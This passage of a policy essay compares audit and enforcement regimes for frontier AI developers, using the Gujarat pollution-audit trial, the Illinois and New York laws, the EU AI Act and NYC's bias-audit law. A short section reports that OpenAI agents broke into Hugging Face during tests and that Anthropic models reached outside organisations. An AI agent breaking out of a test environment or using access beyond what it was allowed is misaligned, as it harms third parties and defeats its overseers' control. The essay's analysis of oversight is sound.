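- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
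- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
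|---|---|---|
| Particulates just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just below the legal limit, when re-measured | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have favoured figures just below the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), which complied without looking suspiciously good. They reported 7 per cent of particulate readings as over the limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it.

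The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from firms responding to the terms on which they worked, and not only from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for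 part of the difference in averages. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected some of the changes to do little on their own. Without random assignment, for instance, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency even if somebody occasionally checked its readings. There is some evidence that the bonus mattered, because reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus began, but the trial had no control group that isolated the bonus's effect.

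In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state. According to J-PAL, software picks the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the officials have any say in who audits which plant. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price. Gujarat's reformers evidently thought a company could safely pay for its audit as long as it couldn't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

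### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

Gujarat's old system had safeguards that the Illinois Act lacks. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could remove those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still misreported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. This is a strong reason to doubt that a ban on shareholdings and result-based fees will be enough in Illinois, although frontier developers will face much more public scrutiny than textile mills.

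Random assignment would help even with very few auditors. If a state drew Tarn's auditor from four qualified firms every year, each firm would have a one-in-four chance of getting the work next year, regardless of what it wrote this year. But Tarn could do favours for all four. The draw might also exclude too many firms, because OpenAI already has agreements with four of the leading evaluators.

AI auditors are also less interchangeable. Any competent technician can measure particulates by the standard method, but Tarn's audit needs people who understand virology, model training and internal controls. A state could deal with this by drawing from complete teams. It could also let Tarn reject one team for a stated reason, such as close ties to a competitor.

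The 20 per cent re-measurement rule would need adapting. With ten developers, it would mean repeating two audits a year, and an auditor with one client would go unchecked in four years out of five. Repeating a fifth of the work in every audit would be better. If an auditor had misreported ten of Tarn's 400 safety tests, a random fifth would include at least one of them about 90 per cent of the time. The checkers would need the version of the model that the auditor tested, so Tarn would have to preserve it.

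Bonuses for accuracy are harder to transfer to AI audits. In Gujarat, the auditor's reading could be compared with the engineers' own measurement. A virology score can be checked in the same way, but an auditor's judgement that a skipped test was material can't be checked by measurement. Auditors paid for matching scores might neglect such judgements.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and the 80 per cent figure shouldn't be used as a forecast for AI. With only ten developers, nobody could run a comparable trial or spot a suspicious cluster of results just below a limit. But the same auditors became more truthful when clients couldn't choose them and somebody rechecked their work, and that finding does carry over. A state could adopt both changes without waiting for its own trial.

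### Evaluators who need the developer

Suppose a nonprofit with eight researchers wants to audit Tarn. It owns no Tarn shares, and foundations pay its salaries. But it runs its other research on $300,000 a year of free computing credits from Tarn, it gets early access to Tarn's models as a favour, and two of its researchers would like to work at Tarn.

The Illinois Act would probably let this nonprofit do the audit, because free credits aren't obviously a "financial interest" in Tarn, but the report would have to disclose any conflicts. Under AB 1405, an official could reasonably decide that the credits impaired the nonprofit's independence. European officials would have to consider any contract for the credits, but could still appoint the nonprofit. None of these rules clearly covers the two researchers' hopes of a job until one of them applies.

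Early access to models may matter most, because an evaluator that can't test new models has little to offer. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessment relies on public information or on limited access that developers control. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations influenced parts of their report, and other evaluators probably feel the same pressure.

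A legal right to access removes part of this dependence, because Tarn can't threaten to withdraw access that the law requires. The nonprofit's other research would still depend on Tarn's goodwill. To avoid this, the nonprofit could give up the credits before the audit or buy computing from a company that doesn't develop frontier models. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing conflicts and restricting financial ties, but disclosure alone wouldn't stop Tarn from canceling the credits after a bad report.

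Many evaluators would reply that contact with the industry enables them to do the job. Somebody who has trained large models knows that engineers often continue training after a test, and might have asked Tarn's staff about those two extra weeks. Uuk, who wants stricter rules, agrees that experience at a developer can be a "genuine asset". If a state excluded everyone who had ever worked for a developer, it might get independent auditors who missed many violations.

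This is a good reply to concerns about auditors' past jobs, but not about their future ones. A researcher who worked at Tarn two years ago brings useful knowledge to the audit, but hoping to work there next year only gives a researcher a reason to be lenient. The rules could let former employees join an audit team once they had sold their shares, provided they didn't review their own work, and bar everyone on the team from accepting a job with the audited developer for a year after the audit.

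A ban on later jobs could make auditors harder to recruit. Developers can often pay far more than a nonprofit, and a talented engineer might refuse to become an auditor if it ruled out every well-paid job in the field for a year. A ban covering only the developer under audit would deter fewer people, though researchers who audited several developers in a year would still have few developers they could join. Audit firms could compensate departing staff for part of the wait and include that in their fees. Tarn could still hire its auditor's best people, but only after a regulator had had a year to check their report.

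## How regulators check audits, and what past checks found

A regulator that receives Tarn's audit report can do anything from filing it to testing the model itself. Each check in this list relies less on the auditor's word than the one above it:

1. *Confirm that the report exists.* A clerk can do this from the developer's website, and will catch a developer that hired nobody.
2. *Read the report.* An official who read the methodology would have caught Tarn's first auditor, who approved the company after seeing a slide presentation and the public chatbot.
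3. *Obtain the work papers*, which are the auditor's notes, copied records and test results. These might show that Tarn finished its biological tests two weeks before it finished training.
4. *Interview staff* at the auditor and the developer. An engineer might mention the extra training even if nobody wrote it down.
5. *Re-perform part of the audit.* Officials go back to Tarn's own records and match each released version to its tests, whatever the auditor wrote.
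6. *Examine the model.* Officials put the virology questions to the released version and see the score for themselves.

The order of these checks is only rough, because examining a model can't show whether the head of safety signed a form. A regulator also doesn't need to use the strongest check on every report. In Gujarat, engineers re-measured a random fifth of the readings, so an auditor who made up a reading couldn't be sure it would go unchecked.

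### What each law lets officials do

| Check | Illinois Act | New York bill | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a report exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | No yearly audit report to look for |
| Read it in full | Only with the developer's redactions | Yes, on request | Yes | The developer's own documents, on request |
| Obtain work papers | No express power | Regulations could add it | For adequacy assessments | Information and documents from the developer |
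| Interview staff | No express power | Regulations could add it | Through an IVO | By voluntary dialogue |
| Re-perform tests | No express power | Regulations could add it | By ordering another adequacy assessment | Yes |
| Examine the model | No express power | Regulations could add it | Through an IVO | Yes |

The New York State Assembly bill would let the Attorney General and the responsible state office "inspect" an unredacted report. That may mean reading it at the developer's premises, since the developer keeps the report and the bill doesn't require sending a copy to the state.

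The bill does not mention work papers, but the state office could place any requirement on accredited verifiers that it considered reasonably necessary for the quality of their work. Every verifier would need accreditation from 2029. The office could therefore require verifiers to keep their work papers and produce them on request, and revoke the accreditation of any that refused. Developers would probably object that the state was obtaining their secrets indirectly. The bill already requires the office to write rules protecting trade secrets, so the office would have reason to handle the papers carefully, but little reason to avoid inspecting them altogether.

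### Reading the Illinois clause closely

Illinois officials have the weakest position in the table because of how the General Assembly worded their access. The Attorney General and the emergency management agency can get the audit report "with redactions, upon request, subject to the redactions permitted under subsection (g)".

An official who wanted the whole report could argue that subsection (g) permits redactions only when a developer publishes a document, and that giving a report to the Attorney General isn't publishing it. The official could also point out that the Act makes the developer keep an unredacted version for years, and exempts unredacted reports from freedom-of-information requests when officials hold them. Both provisions would be odd if officials could never see an unredacted report.

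Tarn's lawyers would answer that this reading makes the words "with redactions" pointless, a result courts try to avoid. They can also explain the other provisions, since the exemption would keep the full report from the public if a developer volunteered it or the state obtained it in a lawsuit. Tarn has the better argument, because the legislature could have written one sentence like New York's and didn't.

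The Attorney General can still challenge a redaction if it isn't necessary on one of the grounds the Act allows, and a developer that publishes a non-compliant document faces a penalty. But the Attorney General would have to decide whether to sue without knowing what the redaction hides. For example, if Tarn's report reads "Tarn did not", followed by a black rectangle and a note citing public safety, the rectangle could cover the words "run the biological test" or instructions for making a pathogen.

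A lawsuit would normally let the state demand documents, including the full report and the auditor's work papers. But the state needs grounds to sue first, and the best grounds may be in the part of the report it can't read. Section 30 preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General might use an existing power to subpoena documents. The Act doesn't specify whether any such power covers an AI audit.

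Regulators can also learn of violations from employees. The Act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. That would cover Tarn's biologist but apparently not the auditor's biologist, who doesn't work for Tarn and may have signed a confidentiality agreement, which the Act lets Tarn demand. An auditor who discovers after signing the report that Tarn lied has no express protection for telling the state.

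Lying to the auditor could itself be a violation, however, because the ban on materially false statements about compliance with a framework isn't limited to public statements. If Tarn told its auditor that every release had passed its tests, knowing this was untrue, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the false statement as well as for the missing test.

### European powers and how far the Commission has used them

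The EU has no yearly audit of frontier developers, so its officials check the developer directly. The AI Office normally starts by asking for documents or information. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, according to *Article 92* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

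Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This is the closest thing to an interview in the article, and it doesn't oblige any particular engineer to talk. A request for access must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Office can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, or more.

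The European Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Its regulation on proceedings requires the case to be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It also requires a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning evidence that would establish a breach if the developer did not rebut it.

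A fine takes longer because the Commission first sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Suppose Tarn told the AI Office that it had tested its released model, but enclosed the records of the earlier version. Tarn could be fined even if nobody meant to deceive. Without such fines, a regulator that relies on written answers would have little to stop developers from answering carelessly. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information.

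#### The first four months

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and describes supervision before then as very cooperative. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright.

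Some of the questions resembled an auditor's. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* lists questions about the access developers give outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A developer that ignores a critical report therefore has to disclose this to a regulator that can fine it.

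In October, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations during its own tests. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

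*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. But on 6 December the Commission still said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. It has announced no Article 92 evaluation, interim measure or fine for any developer of a general-purpose model.

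In September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the AI Act is "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" overstates what the Commission had done, since it had so far only sent letters under the Act, but those letters were three weeks old and investigators usually ask questions first.

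An open letter from several civil society groups, which Uuk also summarises, criticises the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about computing use and test results. The Commission already has the legal power to do this, but nobody has yet seen a case in which it tested a developer's model and compared the score with the one the developer reported.

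#### Whether the Act covers incidents during tests

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may depend on whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research activities and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October, and legal experts had similar doubts.

The companies could argue that the exemption should apply to test environments, because testing is meant to find dangerous behaviour before release. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's argument seems more natural when an agent has attacked somebody else's computers, since the harm then happens outside the laboratory. A court could still decide that the wording of the exemption doesn't allow for that.

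If the companies won, European officials would have little authority over what a developer does with a model before release. Illinois avoids the problem for its own audits by requiring each framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Penalties compared with revenue

The maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold but 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for any company with turnover above €500 million, so it increases with the company's turnover.

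Whether a penalty deters anyone depends on the chance of having to pay it. If a developer gains $G$ from a violation, and a regulator discovers it with probability $p$ and imposes a fine $F$, the violation pays when

$$G > p \times F$$

Suppose Tarn has revenue of $800 million a year, a quarter of it from its newest model. By skipping the biological test, it can release that model two weeks earlier and earn revenue it would otherwise lose:

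$$G = 0.25 \times \$800 \text{ million} \times \frac{14}{365} \approx \$7.7 \text{ million}$$

| Law | Maximum fine for Tarn | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| FRONTIER Act, if the violation lasted 14 days | $14 million | 55% |
| EU AI Act | $24 million | 32% |

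The table overstates how much the larger fines deter, because regulators don't always impose the maximum. European officials have to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the developer has made. If they fined Tarn $8 million, a third of the maximum, the fine alone would deter Tarn only if it thought discovery was at least about 96 per cent likely.

Tarn might also lose customers, and three months off the European market would cost it more than most fines. If Europe accounted for half the new model's revenue, Tarn would lose about $25 million in that time, slightly more than the maximum fine. The calculation also assumes that developers weigh only financial costs and benefits, when a company's engineers may run the test because they want to know the answer. But penalties are meant for developers that don't want to know, and the Illinois penalties are too low to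 deter them.

Illinois's penalties also give companies an incentive to skip the audit. Suppose Tarn knows that a good auditor would find three separate breaches of its framework. If a court treated them as one first violation and two later ones, Tarn could owe $7 million. If it hires no auditor, it owes at most $1 million in the first year. Skipping the audit would be risky, because a missing audit is visible and would invite the Attorney General to investigate. It would still make more sense to set the maximum penalty for a missing audit above the maximum for anything an audit is likely to reveal.

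### New York City's bias audits

New York City's AI audit requirement is older. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have those tools independently audited each year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool accepts 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is

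$$\frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might face a discrimination claim.

#### Looking for the reports

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on a search for these audits by 155 student investigators, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the design. The researchers randomly sampled employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, ranked among the top 100 internship providers or come up in a pilot study. Students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its job listings on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to ask employers to correct any errors.

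Of 391 employers, 18 (4.6 per cent) had posted an audit report and 13 (3.3 per cent) had posted the notice to applicants. Only 267 of the employers had open jobs within the city's jurisdiction when a student checked. Even if all 18 reports came from that group, the share with a report would be under 7 per cent.

The time limit was reasonable, since an applicant is unlikely to search for longer than half an hour, but the search may have missed reports that were online and harder to find. The sample leans towards employers that recruit graduates and interns, so it doesn't represent the city's restaurants and corner shops.

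#### Why a missing audit proved nothing

These numbers could reflect widespread violations, but they don't prove them. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. When an employer has no audit on its website, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law, uses software that falls outside the definition, or has a person read every application.

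The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knew. If only 20 did, and the 18 that posted audits were among them, compliance was 90 per cent. If 200 did, it was 9 per cent. The study's title refers to this problem.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define key terms, including the kind of tool it covers. An employer that is unsure whether its tool qualifies has some reason to decide that it doesn't, because publishing a ratio might help a rejected applicant sue, while not publishing one risks only a small fine. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports fines of $500 for a first violation and $1,500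 for later ones.

The fines are larger than they seem, because the city can count each day of use as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe

$$\$500 + 364 \times \$1{,}500 = \$546{,}500$$

That would get most employers' attention. The trouble was that hardly anyone had reason to expect it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) reported extensive difficulties in locating the audits that did exist. For *Auditing the Audits*, they collected every one they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116. A regulator with a central register would have had the list from the start and could have spent its time reading the audits.

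#### The Comptroller's second look

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision or whether anyone audited it. Complaints could also fail to reach the department. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them never got to the department.

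The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations.

The Comptroller's 17 cases are only potential violations, because the Comptroller was also unsure which tools the law covers. But the difference between 1 and 17 is too large to dismiss. It makes a very clear case for re-performance, since the second group of officials reviewed the same companies and found far more. The department's figure alone would have made it look as if nearly all of them were obeying the law.

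### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer model for frontier AI because it requires yearly audits of a few very large companies. The auditor gives an overall opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

European officials get fuller audit reports than Illinois officials will. A platform may remove confidential passages from the version it publishes, but it must send the Commission the complete report. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them.

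One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that failed a single obligation gets the same overall opinion as one that failed twenty. A regulator comparing platforms or auditors therefore has to compare the conclusions on each obligation. Even then, a difference might come from the platforms or from how strict the auditors were. Having two firms assess the same obligation at the same platform would distinguish between these explanations.

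The Commission doesn't have to wait for an audit or accept its conclusion. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Among other objections, the Commission considered it deceptive that X let anyone buy "verified" status without meaningfully checking who they were.

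An auditor could have missed that without overlooking any evidence, because the blue tick was visible to everyone and the dispute was about whether its design deceived people. A private auditor can only predict how the Commission and the courts will decide such a question. Once the Commission has published its reasoning, auditors of other platforms can better judge which designs it will consider deceptive. Frontier AI auditors will need similar guidance on words such as "substantially" and "material" in the Illinois Act, which no official has yet interpreted.

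The case also took two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine. If proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, a decision would come in January 2029. By then the companies would have replaced the models involved many times, so interim measures may matter more for AI than they have for social networks.

### The same faults in frontier AI laws

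Illinois has avoided the worst fault in the New York City law, which is that the city never had a list of employers to compare with the audits. From January 2027, every large frontier developer must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois emergency management agency, which publishes a list of those that have filed. From 2028, officials can compare that list with the audit reports to see which developers are missing.

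The list doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer that wrongly believes it is exempt won't be on it. Officials can often check a company's revenue, but few outsiders know whether it has used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. A developer close to that threshold might avoid counting carefully. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than the maximum for skipping an audit. The agency could ask every AI company with enough revenue for its computing total, though the Act gives it no express power to require an answer.

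Complaints should work somewhat better than they did for hiring tools, because several of Tarn's employees will notice that it skipped a biological test, even though the public won't. Illinois requires large developers to give such employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation, and lets the employees use the Attorney General's hotline. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also set up a whistleblower tool. The hotline staff will need to know where to send calls about frontier models, since the city's helpline often failed to send calls about hiring tools to the right place.

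An Illinois audit also includes a conclusion about whether the company complied, which a bias audit doesn't. If the auditor reports that Tarn didn't substantially comply, the Attorney General has an obvious starting point for an investigation. Clean reports are the greater risk because nobody has a duty to check them. The Comptroller found the 17 potential violations by reviewing companies that officials had already checked and mostly cleared.

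Lack of money need not stop Illinois from checking audits, because the state can charge large developers proportionate shares of the cost of administering the Act. If ten developers each paid $200,000 a year, the state would have $2 million, enough to repeat a good part of two or three audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Repeating audit work would be the cheapest improvement available to Illinois, but the state would first have to give its officials the right to see the full report, the work papers and the model.
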